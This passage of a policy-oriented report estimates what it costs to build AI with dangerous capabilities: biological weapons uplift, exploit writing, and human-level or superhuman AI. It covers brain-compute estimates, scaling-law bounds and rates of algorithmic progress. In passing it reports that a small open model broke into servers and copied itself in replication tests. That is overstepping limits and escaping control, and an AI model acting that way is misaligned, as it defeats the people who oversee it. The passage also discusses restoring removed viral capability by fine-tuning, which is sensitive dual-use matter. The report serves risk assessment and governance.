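Many people would not need a private copy. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards. Companies have since strengthened those safeguards, so a private copy may matter more now than it did in 2025.

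The cost of reaching CB-1 depends on whether a mid-2025 level of help is enough. Anthropic treats both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 as if they had CB-1 ability, but finds it hard to be confident that any particular model does. If the threshold requires a model as good as these, the only firm upper bound is their training cost, which Anthropic hasn't published.

### Specialised biological models

Chatbots learn mainly from text, while biological design models learn from protein or DNA sequences and can predict the effect of a mutation or propose new sequences. They also tend to be much cheaper to train than chatbots.

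Evo, a 2024 model that generates DNA, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Training it took 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP by the earlier rule of thumb, or about $10,000 in hardware rental. Researchers have used Evo to design working bacterial proteins, some very unlike known ones, and it was one of the models used to design the 16 viable bacteria-infecting viruses described earlier. The largest version of its successor, Evo 2, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about nine trillion tokens. By the same rule, its training took 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or $1.7 million in rental.

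In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI required companies to report any model that they trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general reporting threshold of 10^26. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A lower compute threshold for biological models was reasonable, but 10^23 operations is a poor guide to danger. Evo used one eighth of that amount, while the largest version of Evo 2 used 22 times as much. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that small purpose-built tools still outperform large biological models on specific tasks, and that the large models generalise poorly to unfamiliar cases. More compute therefore doesn't reliably give a model more dangerous capabilities.

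The word "mainly" also left a gap for general models trained partly on biological data. Suppose a company trains a general model with 10^25 FLOP and 2% of its data consists of biological sequences. The model receives 2 × 10^23 FLOP of biological training, twice the lower limit, but only the limit of 10^26 FLOP applies.

Specialised models are also widely available. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of 1,107 biological AI tools from 76 countries. Of the leading tools that the survey classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. Leaving dangerous data out of training helps only partly. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, but another team later fine-tuned it and restored a modest part of the missing ability.

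A weapons programme would still need more than a design model, because proposing a sequence, building a working organism and giving it dangerous properties are separate achievements. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that researchers then confirmed in experiments.

These models also aren't "general AI" in any useful sense. Evo can't explain its output, order materials or deal with a failed experiment, so its cost shouldn't be included in an estimate for dangerous general AI. Ho and Berg suggest that language models spread existing abilities to more people, while design tools could make the worst attacks more severe.

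The distinction is less clear when a general model operates the specialised one. Every language model tested on ABC-Bench, a set of biology tasks for AI agents, beat the median expert at designing DNA fragments and automating laboratory work. In three real experiments, a robot running programs written by OpenAI's o4-mini assembled DNA correctly. Such a combination can supply some of the skill a user lacks, as well as knowledge, but the user still needs the robot.

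### The estimate of 10^35 FLOP

Choussat argued in November 2025 that a system able to give expert advice in every scientific field might take 10^35 FLOP to train, and used biological weapons as the main example of the danger. The figure comes from a scaling calculation of how much training compute a model would need for its scientific writing to become indistinguishable from a human's. Choussat expected better chips and methods to put such a system within reach of a leading company by the early 2030s and, in one scenario, within reach of a start-up with $110 million in 2035.

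The table compares this figure with some much smaller ones.

| Computation | FLOP | Rent at the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| Evo | 1.3 × 10^22 | $10,000 |
| The 2023 line for biological models | 10^23 | $77,000 |
| Evo 2 (largest version) | 2.2 × 10^24 | $1.7 million |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | $3.1 million |
| A million H100s running for a year | 3.1 × 10^28 | $24 billion |
| Choussat's figure | 10^35 | $77 quadrillion |

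The last sum is hundreds of times the world's annual economic output. No model from 2025 was trained with anywhere near 10^35 FLOP, and a million H100s running for a year would perform less than a millionth of that. Yet the best model scored 43.8% in 2025 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own fields.

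A model that can answer hard questions may still guide a long project badly, as the flawed plans from the Mythos Preview exercise show. But a weapons developer needs correct advice only at the few points where the project would otherwise fail. The model doesn't have to imitate a scientist perfectly in every field, and its advice would be enough even if any expert could tell that a machine wrote it.

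Choussat presents the calculation as a soft ceiling on the cost. It may be right as a ceiling, but it is not a useful estimate of the minimum cost of reaching this threshold. A government that relied on it would not expect AI to give dangerous advice until the 2030s, although Anthropic already applies its CB-1 safeguards to several models.

### Hacking

Hacking requires no laboratory, so a model with access to a computer can do the work as well as provide the knowledge. The biology trials found a large uplift on computer tasks and a small one on laboratory work. If that pattern holds elsewhere, AI should help hackers more than it helps weapons makers.

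In the best-known case, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos* that a general release would have let attackers find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser.

An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found that Mythos Preview was a real advance in writing exploits, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but that its practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear. It would therefore give the most help to people who know of a flaw but can't exploit it. Later models improved less, with Mythos 5 scoring only modestly above Mythos Preview on Anthropic's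 hacking tests.

In April 2026, the security company AISLE tested whether much smaller models could match the published discoveries. It gave them the sections of code that contained some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight models recognised the main example, including one with only 3.6 billion active parameters.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Mythos Preview had to search whole programs, while the small models were given the relevant code, which removes most of the search. A model that flags every piece of code as flawed would also pass such a test, so the false alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate. Recognising a flaw also falls far short of writing a working exploit, which is where Epoch AI found the clearest advance.

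However, an attacker could make up for part of this difference with ordinary software that divides a program into sections and passes each one to a cheap model. Suppose a program has 10,000 sections, one of which contains a serious flaw, and the model wrongly flags 1% of the others. The attacker then has about 100 false alarms to check, which is tedious but feasible. At a false-alarm rate of 30%, there would be about 3,000, and the cheap model would save much less work. A stronger model could check the alarms, but the estimate would then have to include its cost.

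The minimum cost is already close to zero for attacks on easy targets, as Palisade's replication tests showed. Those tests don't establish whether a 27-billion-parameter model like the one they used could match Mythos Preview against well-defended software. The published flaws are becoming less useful for comparing the two, because newer models may have been trained on descriptions of them. A fair comparison would need unpublished flaws, complete programs to search and a requirement to produce working exploits.

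## Human-level and broadly superhuman ability as the threshold

Broadly superhuman AI is the hardest of the four thresholds to estimate a cost for, because nobody has built a system that meets it. Most estimates start from the human brain, the one general intelligence known to work, and calculate how much computing power would match it. The published estimates include much less analysis of the further step from matching the brain to outperforming every human.

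### Three levels of ability

"Human-level" can mean matching an average adult or matching the best humans. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, uses a demanding version, in which a system can invent new science and technology as well as John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computing. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) defines the third level, broadly superhuman AI, by the ability to figure things out rather than by knowledge. For example, a system that knows nothing about cryptocurrency but becomes a world expert in a day would qualify.

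By the ordering rule, a broadly superhuman system costs at least as much as either of the others. We can't tell by logic alone which of those two is cheaper, because a machine could be brilliant at physics and still be worse than most people at ordinary jobs.

### Counting the brain's operations

The most thorough estimate of the brain's computing power comes from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who consulted more than 30 experts. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), he mainly counts the signals that pass between brain cells.

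1. The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons.
2. Each neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second.
3. Working out the effect of one signal on the receiving neuron takes 1 to 100 FLOP.
4. Multiplying these gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

The same range also covers 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron to compute whether each of the brain's 10^11 neurons fires. Carlsmith thinks learning probably fits within it too, though this is less certain. Carlsmith's overall judgement is that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

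One H100 delivers about 10^15 FLOP/s, the speed used in earlier sections, so the range runs from one hundredth of an H100 to 100 H100s.

As a check, Carlsmith scaled up from the retina, which researchers understand better than the rest of the brain. An old estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec implies 10^12 to 10^15 operations a second for the whole brain, while recent neural network models of the retina imply 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives these figures less weight because the retina differs from the rest of the brain, and because the network models may use far more computation than the retina's task requires.

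Each of these figures is an amount of computation that would be enough. Carlsmith compares the task to counting the bricks in an old bridge, from which a builder can learn that 100,000 bricks are enough but not whether 50,000 would be. The estimate also covers only arithmetic. Carlsmith's full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data quickly enough to keep its processors busy.

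### The case for one gaming card

Byrnes argued in 2023 that 10^14 FLOP/s is more than enough to run a von Neumann-level system at human speed. The argument changes Carlsmith's count in four ways:

- The brain probably has closer to 10^14 synapses than 10^15, so at most about 10^14 signals cross them each second.
- One FLOP per signal is plenty. In one model that Byrnes finds plausible, the branches of a neuron do little more than combine signals with AND and OR.
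- A program could use the brain's learning method without imitating neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that multiplies them, which is far slower. Byrnes takes off a factor of about 100 for this.
- The brain spends some of its effort on things like smell, which a scientist could do without.

The first two changes give 10^14 FLOP/s. The others would lower the estimate to about 10^12, so Byrnes calls 10^14 a very conservative upper bound. An Nvidia RTX 4090, a top gaming card in early 2023, performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Byrnes gives a 75% probability that a PC with one such card would be enough, and an 85% probability that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 would be enough to run at a fifth of human speed or better.

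These probabilities apply about three years after the method becomes widely known, once programmers have had time to make it efficient. They are forecasts of how far the current minimum would fall after a discovery that nobody has made yet. They cover only the cost of running the system.

Byrnes does not justify the size of the factor of 100. His safety margin depends on it, although the figure of 10^14 does not. David Dalrymple, another AI researcher, would allow 1,000 FLOP per second for each synapse instead of about one, mainly because of the chemistry of learning. That gives 10^17 FLOP/s, and without the factor of 100, Byrnes has no margin to cover the increase.

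Today's language models offer a partial check. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so producing 21 tokens a second, the rate in the earlier example of 87 copies, takes about 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s. An RTX 4090 can do 50 times that, but it can't run R1 because the model's parameters take up 671 gigabytes and the card has 24 gigabytes of memory.

### Memory and sparse connections

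A brain-like system could have the same problem as R1. Storing 10^14 synapses at one byte each would take 100 terabytes, the memory of more than 4,000 RTX 4090s.

Byrnes thinks the brain stores far less than this. GPT-3 could probably fit in 100 gigabytes, and Byrnes guesses that it held a hundred times as much general knowledge as any person, so one person's general knowledge would fit in one gigabyte. About a tenth of the cortex holds this kind of knowledge, which suggests ten gigabytes for the whole cortex. A person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also accumulate about ten gigabytes. An RTX 4090 can read that much from its memory 100 times a second.

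In 2024, Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader pointed out that Kim Peek, a man with an extraordinary memory, had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. A hundred gigabytes doesn't fit on the card, but Byrnes kept the same probabilities because they already allowed for errors of this size. Most memories are also not in use at any given moment, so a PC could perhaps keep them in its slower main memory.

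Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about the efficiency of brains and chips, raised a more serious objection. A graphics chip reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies dense grids of numbers, and most neurons in the brain have no connection to each other. A chip that treats the brain as a dense grid has to process at least ten times as many connections, most of them zeros, and update them about 100 times a second:

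10^15 connections × 100 updates a second = 10^17 FLOP/s

If the chip skips the zeros, it has to fetch about one byte from memory for each operation. That is 10^14 bytes a second, a hundred times the memory bandwidth of an RTX 4090. Cannell adds that compressing the brain's knowledge would not help, because compact storage generally takes more computation to use.

Byrnes replied that if the brain's bulky storage saved computation, the brain should do more thinking per FLOP than GPT-3, but estimated that it does less. In that estimate, a tenth of the cortex uses about 3 × 10^12 FLOP in the 0.3 seconds a thought might take, while running GPT-3 once and updating it takes about 3 × 10^11. Byrnes also expects programmers to replace whole groups of neurons with simpler code, so that the sparse connections never have to be simulated.

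This reply depends on treating one pass through GPT-3, which yields roughly one word, as equal to a human thought, which overrates GPT-3. Progress in small models since GPT-3 does support Byrnes's case. Qwen3.6-27B, which broke into servers and copied itself in Palisade's tests, has less than a sixth of GPT-3's parameters. But neither model shows that a system with von Neumann's abilities would fit on a gaming graphics card.

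This dispute matters less to a government than the thousandfold gap suggests. If Cannell is right, one system needs about a hundred H100s, which together rent for $277 an hour. By Scher and colleagues' estimates, inspectors could have trouble finding the chips whether there were a hundred of them or only one.

### Much lower and higher guesses

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn about superintelligence, guessed far lower than Byrnes. He would not be surprised if people eventually got human-level AI to run on a home computer from 1995, after perhaps a hundred or a thousand years of work. Such a computer performed around 10^8 operations a second, a millionth of Byrnes's figure. He also suggested that a superintelligence could probably write a human-equivalent program for a 286, an Intel chip from 1982.

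The claim about the 286 has two problems. A modest video feed of 640 by 480 pixels at 25 frames a second contains 7.7 million pixels a second, and a typical 286 ran at only 6 to 12 million clock cycles a second, too few for even a couple of operations on each pixel. A system without eyesight could avoid this problem, since blind people are no less intelligent. The second problem, limited memory, is harder to avoid. The chip can address only 16 megabytes, and Byrnes doubts that this can hold enough knowledge to deal with the world as well as a person does. Byrnes found no written argument for Yudkowsky's figures, so they are best read as one person's intuition about the ultimate minimum.

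Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a better reason to expect a low threshold. Chess seems to tax human intelligence, yet a program much smaller than an insect's brain can beat any human at it. The human brain is better suited to science than to chess, but nobody knows by how much. Christiano thought it conceivable that a mind only as smart as a crow, but designed for science, would far outperform humans at it. Ravens have about a fortieth as many neurons as people. If computing power scales with the number of neurons, Carlsmith's central estimate for the human brain implies that matching a raven's brain takes about 2.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

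The highest guess came from Metaculus, a forecasting website. In early 2023, the median of 108 forecasts was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for a system that matches humans, measured five years after the first demonstration. That is 3,000 times Byrnes's figure, even though the Metaculus test is much easier than matching von Neumann.

The easier test should not have the higher minimum under the ordering rule, but the two estimates may refer to different dates. Byrnes suggests that a huge language model could pass the Metaculus test by brute force before anyone discovers the more efficient method that a von Neumann-level system would need. Until then, the current minimum for the test could be close to what the forecasters expected.

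### A lifetime of learning

The brain also provides an estimate of training compute. A person takes about 30 years to grow up and become an expert, which is roughly 10^9 seconds:

training compute = brain FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds

| Brain estimate | H100s to run one copy | Training compute | Rent for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 FLOP/s (Byrnes) | 0.1 | 10^23 FLOP | $77,000 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s (Carlsmith) | 1 | 10^24 FLOP | $770,000 |
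| 10^17 FLOP/s (Cannell) | 100 | 10^26 FLOP | $77 million |

By the lowest figure, training a human-level system would take a third as much compute as training GPT-3. The middle figure equals the compute limit for a training run in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

*Foom & Doom 1* gives an even lower estimate. Byrnes expects a consumer graphics card to be enough even for training from scratch, with a thousandth of the compute developers were using for language models in 2022. The largest of those models took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so this implies about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which one RTX 4090 could perform in a year. The same card would take 38 years to perform 10^23 FLOP, so the claim depends on most of the factor of 100 that Byrnes left unjustified.

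A child starts with a brain that evolution has already designed, and the lifetime calculation leaves out what it took to produce that design. Byrnes replies that the design has to fit in the human genome, which holds less than a gigabyte. Most of the cortex also seems to repeat the same basic circuit. On this view, a small team could work out the starting design by trial and error. The genome's size limits the design's length, but a short program can still be very hard to find.

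If an AI learns the way people do, training it would take little computation relative to running it. Raising an engineer for 20 years would take about 20 times as much computation as one year of the engineer's work. Byrnes contrasts this with a ratio of several hundred million that Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who writes about AI, apparently extrapolated from language models. At a ratio of 20, keeping a trained model secret would offer little protection, because almost anyone able to run one could train another.

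### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra used the lifetime calculation in a much larger forecast of how much compute it would take to train AI with an impact like that of the industrial revolution. The forecast combined six estimates based on biology. According to Epoch AI, the two extremes are the lifetime anchor, which counts the computation that one brain performs while growing up, and the evolution anchor, which counts the computation performed since the first neurons.

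Most of the anchors in between assume a network that does as much computation per second as the brain but needs far more examples to learn, as current networks do. The training compute then depends on how long the system has to act before it learns whether it succeeded. At 10^15 FLOP/s, an attempt that lasts one second takes 10^15 FLOP, and one that lasts a day takes 86,400 times as much.

Byrnes's *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021) explains why Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight. Cotra began with 10^24 FLOP, but multiplied it by a factor centred on 1,000 because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. Also, training a model with 10^24 FLOP cost only about $10 million in 2019, which several companies could easily have afforded, yet none of them had produced transformative AI.

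Byrnes objects that Carlsmith's conversion from synapses to FLOP already accounts for the difference between brains and chips, so the factor of 1,000 counts it twice. The right factor may be below one. For example, thirty neurons can form a loop that produces a steady rhythm, and a programmer can replace that loop with a single sine function. The companies also couldn't have used a learning method that nobody had discovered.

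Both can be right because they estimate different minimums. The companies' failure is evidence that the current minimum was above 10^24 FLOP in 2019. It is very weak evidence about the ultimate minimum, the one that matters if someone finds the brain's method.

The evolution anchor is at the other extreme. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) puts it at 10^45 FLOP, though other summaries of Cotra's report usually give about 10^41. The lower figure is roughly 10^21 animals, nearly all of them nematode worms, times 10^4 FLOP/s each, times 10^16 seconds. Critics point out that this covers only the animals' neurons. Repeating evolution would also require simulating their environment, which could take many orders of magnitude more compute.

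### The scaling-law bound

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI made a calculation that doesn't rely on biology. It assumes that a model whose scientific writing passes for an expert's could do the scientific work itself. Choussat's figure of 10^35 FLOP comes from the same kind of calculation. (This Barnett is not the one whose definition of catastrophic danger appears in earlier sections.)

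Their starting point is an equation fitted to real training runs:

prediction error = E + 306/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the unpredictability of human writing, which no model can remove. The other two terms measure how much the model's writing differs from a human's.

1. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that readers should need about 21,000 tokens, or roughly four scientific papers, to tell the difference.
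2. It also assumes that people need about 53 times as much text as a perfect judge, so a perfect judge should need about 400 tokens.
3. For a perfect judge to be 90% sure after 400 tokens, the last two terms have to add up to about 0.0055.
4. The cheapest model that achieves this has about 9 × 10^14 parameters and trains on 2 × 10^18 tokens.
5. By the earlier rule of thumb (6 × parameters × tokens), that takes about 10^34 FLOP.

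If the judge only has to be 80% sure, the answer is about 2 × 10^35, so 10^35 is within the range of reasonable settings.

The result is extremely sensitive to its assumptions, because required compute grows with roughly the 6.5th power of the amount of text the judge needs. Epoch AI calls the ratio between the amount of text people need and the amount a perfect judge needs perhaps the most subjective number in the model. Its plausible range is about 10 to 290, and going from one end to the other changes the compute estimate by a factor of nearly four billion.

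Training data is another problem, since this model would need almost 60,000 times the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba reported for Qwen3. Epoch AI also estimates that delays inside current hardware would cap a training run at about 3 × 10^30 FLOP, so nobody could complete the 10^35 FLOP run on existing chips within a reasonable time.

### Which estimates are upper bounds

| Estimate | Training compute | What it bounds from above |
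|---|---|---|
| Lifetime calculation | 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP | The ultimate minimum for human-level ability, if the brain estimate is high enough |
| Cotra's adjusted lifetime anchor | About 10^27 FLOP | Nothing (it is a best guess) |
| Scaling-law calculation | About 10^35 FLOP | The current minimum in 2023, if the trend holds and the data exist |
| Evolution anchor | 10^41 or 10^45 FLOP | The ultimate minimum, if simulating the environment costs little |

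The lifetime calculation gives an upper bound on the computation needed by the most efficient possible program, because a program with a brain's starting design can learn what a person learns in 30 years using only the computation a brain does in that time. It doesn't bound the current minimum, because nobody knows how to write such a program.

The scaling-law calculation gives an upper bound on the current minimum, and therefore on the ultimate minimum. Epoch AI calls the bound soft because a model may be able to reason well without imitating human writing perfectly. In its forecast, Epoch AI adjusted the estimates towards 10^25 FLOP, the size of the largest training run in 2023. The same adjustment lowers an estimate of 10^35 FLOP to about 10^32 FLOP.

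None of the four is a lower bound, and none directly estimates the cost of outperforming everyone.

### Late-2026 models as evidence

Companies rarely publish how much compute they use to train their best models. According to Epoch AI figures cited by Astral Codex Ten, the compute used in the largest training runs grows about 3.6-fold a year. Three years of that growth from 10^25 FLOP gives about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in late 2026. This extrapolation could easily be several times too high or too low.

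Models of this generation often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *Foom & Doom 1* used the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, as an example of a question that might stay open for lack of an insight. An AI-assisted proof followed in November 2026. In parts of mathematics, AI now works at or above von Neumann's level, but METR found that people still do essential work in AI training.

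Given this record, the largest estimates look far too high for scientific ability. The scaling-law figure is based on 2023 methods, so a fair comparison has to count better methods as well as more compute. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the two together grow 10.7-fold a year, which puts late-2026 models at the equivalent of about 10^28 FLOP. These models are contributing to major discoveries with a millionth or less of the compute in the scaling-law calculation. The evolution anchor is at least ten trillion times larger than 10^28.

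The lifetime anchor is harder to judge. Late-2026 models were probably trained with hundreds of times more than 10^24 FLOP and still don't match people at everything. Cotra's factor of 1,000 would explain this. So would Byrnes's view that language models are the wrong kind of system, and that a brain-like one would learn from much less. Byrnes predicted in 2025 that language models would never carry out ambitious projects alone, such as growing a company to $1 billion in annual revenue. Their success in mathematics makes that prediction less convincing but doesn't refute it, because a proof is much easier to check than a business plan.

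### One strong system or many copies

A single AI with von Neumann's ability would not be broadly superhuman. Superhuman ability can come from a more capable system or from many copies of a human-level one, and these add to different parts of the cost.

The extra cost of a more capable system is mainly the cost of training it. Byrnes expects going from human-level to superhuman ability to add little difficulty, and gives the example of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to go far beyond it. One critic replied that going far beyond that level probably took 30 to 300 times as much compute as reaching it. If the same held for a general system that reached human level at 10^24 FLOP, a superhuman one would take 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or $23 million to $230 million in compute rental.

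Copies add only to the running cost:

| Computing power per copy | H100s for 1,000 copies | H100s for a million copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 FLOP/s | 100 | 100,000 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 100,000 | 100 million |

A million H100s rent for about $24 billion a year. The cost would be lower if copies of the model shared one set of parameters. At the earlier rate of 87 copies on 16 H100s, a million copies of an R1-sized model would need about 184,000 chips. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre of that size.

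Nobody knows how many copies would be enough. Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023) describes the feared jump as one from a single human's capability to that of a whole civilisation. In a related online exchange, one participant took this to mean ten billion brains. At ten GPUs per brain, that would require 100 billion GPUs and 100 terawatts, about 30 times the world's average electricity output. Another replied that ten million brains would probably be enough, and perhaps far fewer, because human economies coordinate so badly. *Foom & Doom 1* describes a scenario with a million von Neumanns who think much faster than people and share their thoughts directly.

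Running many copies of a human-level system produces a superhuman one only if the original is already very good, because a million average people can't do von Neumann's work by dividing it among themselves.

Some kinds of harm require only one or a few copies of a system. Byrnes thinks that one or a few von Neumann-level systems could probably cause a deadly pandemic, and doubts that more powerful AI controlled by responsible people would prevent it. The minimum cost of that kind of harm is the cost of a single system. Disempowering humanity, which is the test in the Sanders and Casar bill, would probably require a much stronger system or a great many copies.

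Even then, as with replicating systems that earn money or use stolen machines, whoever starts the process may have to pay for only the first few copies. Byrnes expects that by the time such systems exist, the world will have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of them.

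## How fast the cost of reaching each threshold falls

Every cost in the earlier sections applies only to a particular date, because developers keep finding better training methods and better data that reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability. This reduction is called algorithmic progress, and estimates of its speed range from less than twofold to about 60-fold a year.

### Fitting a line to the cheapest models

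The simplest way to measure the fall has four steps.

1. Choose a score on a fixed set of tests.
2. List the models that reached it, with their release dates and training compute.
3. Keep only the models that used less compute than every earlier model on the list.
4. Plot their compute against time on a logarithmic scale and fit a straight line. The slope gives the annual rate.

For example, if the least compute needed to reach a score falls from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP in ten months, the annual rate of decline is 10^(12/10), or about 16-fold.

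Aaron Scher, the lead author of the draft treaty, used this method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) for MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Scher combined compute estimates for models released between 2023 and 2025 with their scores on an index that averages ten tests, and fitted a separate line for each score level. A weighted mean of the slopes implies that the compute needed falls about 60-fold a year, halving every two months. The median slope implies a 16-fold fall, or a halving every 2.9 months. Scher chose the weights by judgement, and the median is less sensitive to a few extreme lines. For the following year, Scher forecast a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

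Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, came out about seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B, scored higher and took roughly a tenth as much compute to train. At that pace, the compute needed to reach a given score would fall about 40-fold in a year.

### Slower estimates

Epoch AI's older estimate, from 2024, is much lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that Epoch AI used 231 models and found that the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, with an interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which is a little under threefold a year. The estimate covers models from 2012 to 2023 and measures how well they predict text, not how well they do on tests. It also leaves out everything developers do after pre-training.

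*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of running a model to reach a given test score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and late 2025. Competition and cheaper hardware explain part of this. Any company can offer open-weight models, so they carry little markup. Among these models, the price fell about threefold a year after adjusting for cheaper hardware, which gives an estimate of the part due to better algorithms.

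The first threefold reduction applies to the cost of creating a dangerous system, and the second to the cost of running each copy. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

### Why the estimates disagree

AI companies rarely publish their training compute, so each line may depend on only a few models. At one score level, Scher's data gives a fall of 30,000-fold a year. Epoch AI describes an even more extreme case, in which OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. A fivefold fall every month would be about 240 million-fold (5^12) a year. It is likelier that Grok 4 used far more compute than it needed, and that a line through these two models mostly measures that excess.

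Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, made a similar objection to Scher's result. Scher then removed the two models Shah suspected most, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B. The weighted mean fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah forecast a fall of about 13-fold over the following year, which was fairly similar to what Scher expected.

The choice of developers can matter even more. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tracked the least compute that reached a low score on a general knowledge test. That minimum fell 50-fold among major developers in roughly two years, but about 8,000-fold with small developers included. They also found that a single company's models can differ more than 40-fold in efficiency. A method that always picks the model that used the least compute will favour lucky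 results and mistaken compute estimates. Progress shared by the whole field was only 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year.

Contaminated tests make the cost appear to fall faster than it does. A newer model may have seen the questions in training, or its developer may have tuned it for that kind of test. *How far behind are open models* compares open-weight models with the best closed ones on 17 tests. The open models trail by four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Open models have therefore probably caught up less than they appear to have on public tests.

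Reasoning training moves part of the cost from training to running. Before reasoning training, Qwen3-30B-A3B was about as capable as the older model. Afterward, it beat the older model when it worked through problems at length, but it used so many more tokens that it cost more to run. This still saves money for someone who wants a single dangerous copy, but it may not for someone who wants thousands.

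Distillation also makes costs appear to fall faster, because the usual figures leave out the cost of the stronger model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation can reduce compute several-fold across a broad range of abilities, and by much more for a narrow one. Scher deliberately includes these savings to measure how quickly others can catch up once a capability exists. That rate doesn't show how quickly the first system to reach a new capability becomes affordable.

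Epoch AI's older method has a different weakness, which is that it assumes all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers base their choice of how much compute to use partly on how good their methods are, which biases the result. Epoch AI says the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than its estimate. Its current best guess, with all kinds of training included, is a 10-fold fall each year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

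### Methods that work better at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. Most of the improvements saved about the same proportion of compute at every scale, and together they reduced the compute needed by less than 10-fold.

Two changes saved more compute as training runs grew: the switch from LSTMs, an earlier type of network, to transformers, and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total saving of 3,360-fold for a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. These two changes account for 88% of that saving on a logarithmic scale. For very small training runs, they estimate a total saving of less than 100-fold.

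This makes past rates a poor guide to the future. If a developer had adopted transformers in 2018 and afterwards changed only the size of its training runs, its models would seem to become more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but not when compared with the previous year's transformer. In one such comparison by Gundlach and colleagues, the same series of models improves by 63% a year against LSTMs and by 0% against ordinary transformers. Developers who first reach a capability today already use transformers, so only new methods can make that capability cheaper.

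The finding is partly reassuring about small clusters, because a method that saves a lot of compute on 100,000 chips may save little on 16. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from an earlier version of the study to calculate that, with training runs held at 10^18 FLOP, the compute needed halves about every 13 months instead of every 7. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, found even slower progress in direct experiments with up to 10^19 FLOP. Between 2019 and 2025, better data alone cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better model designs alone cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han warn that harder tests, such as coding, could give very different numbers.

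But these experiments use far less compute than a small cluster can supply. Sixteen H100s perform 10^19 FLOP in about ten minutes and 10^22 in a week, which is close to the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 3,360-fold saving. Their result is therefore much less reassuring about a 16-chip project than the phrase "small scale" suggests. The 3,360-fold estimate is also uncertain, because they extrapolated it from training runs at least thousands of times smaller.

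*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises another doubt. Developers may have found methods that favour large training runs because they were planning large runs. If a treaty limited everyone to small runs, researchers would have good reason to look for methods that work well at that scale.

### From 10^26 to 10^22 FLOP

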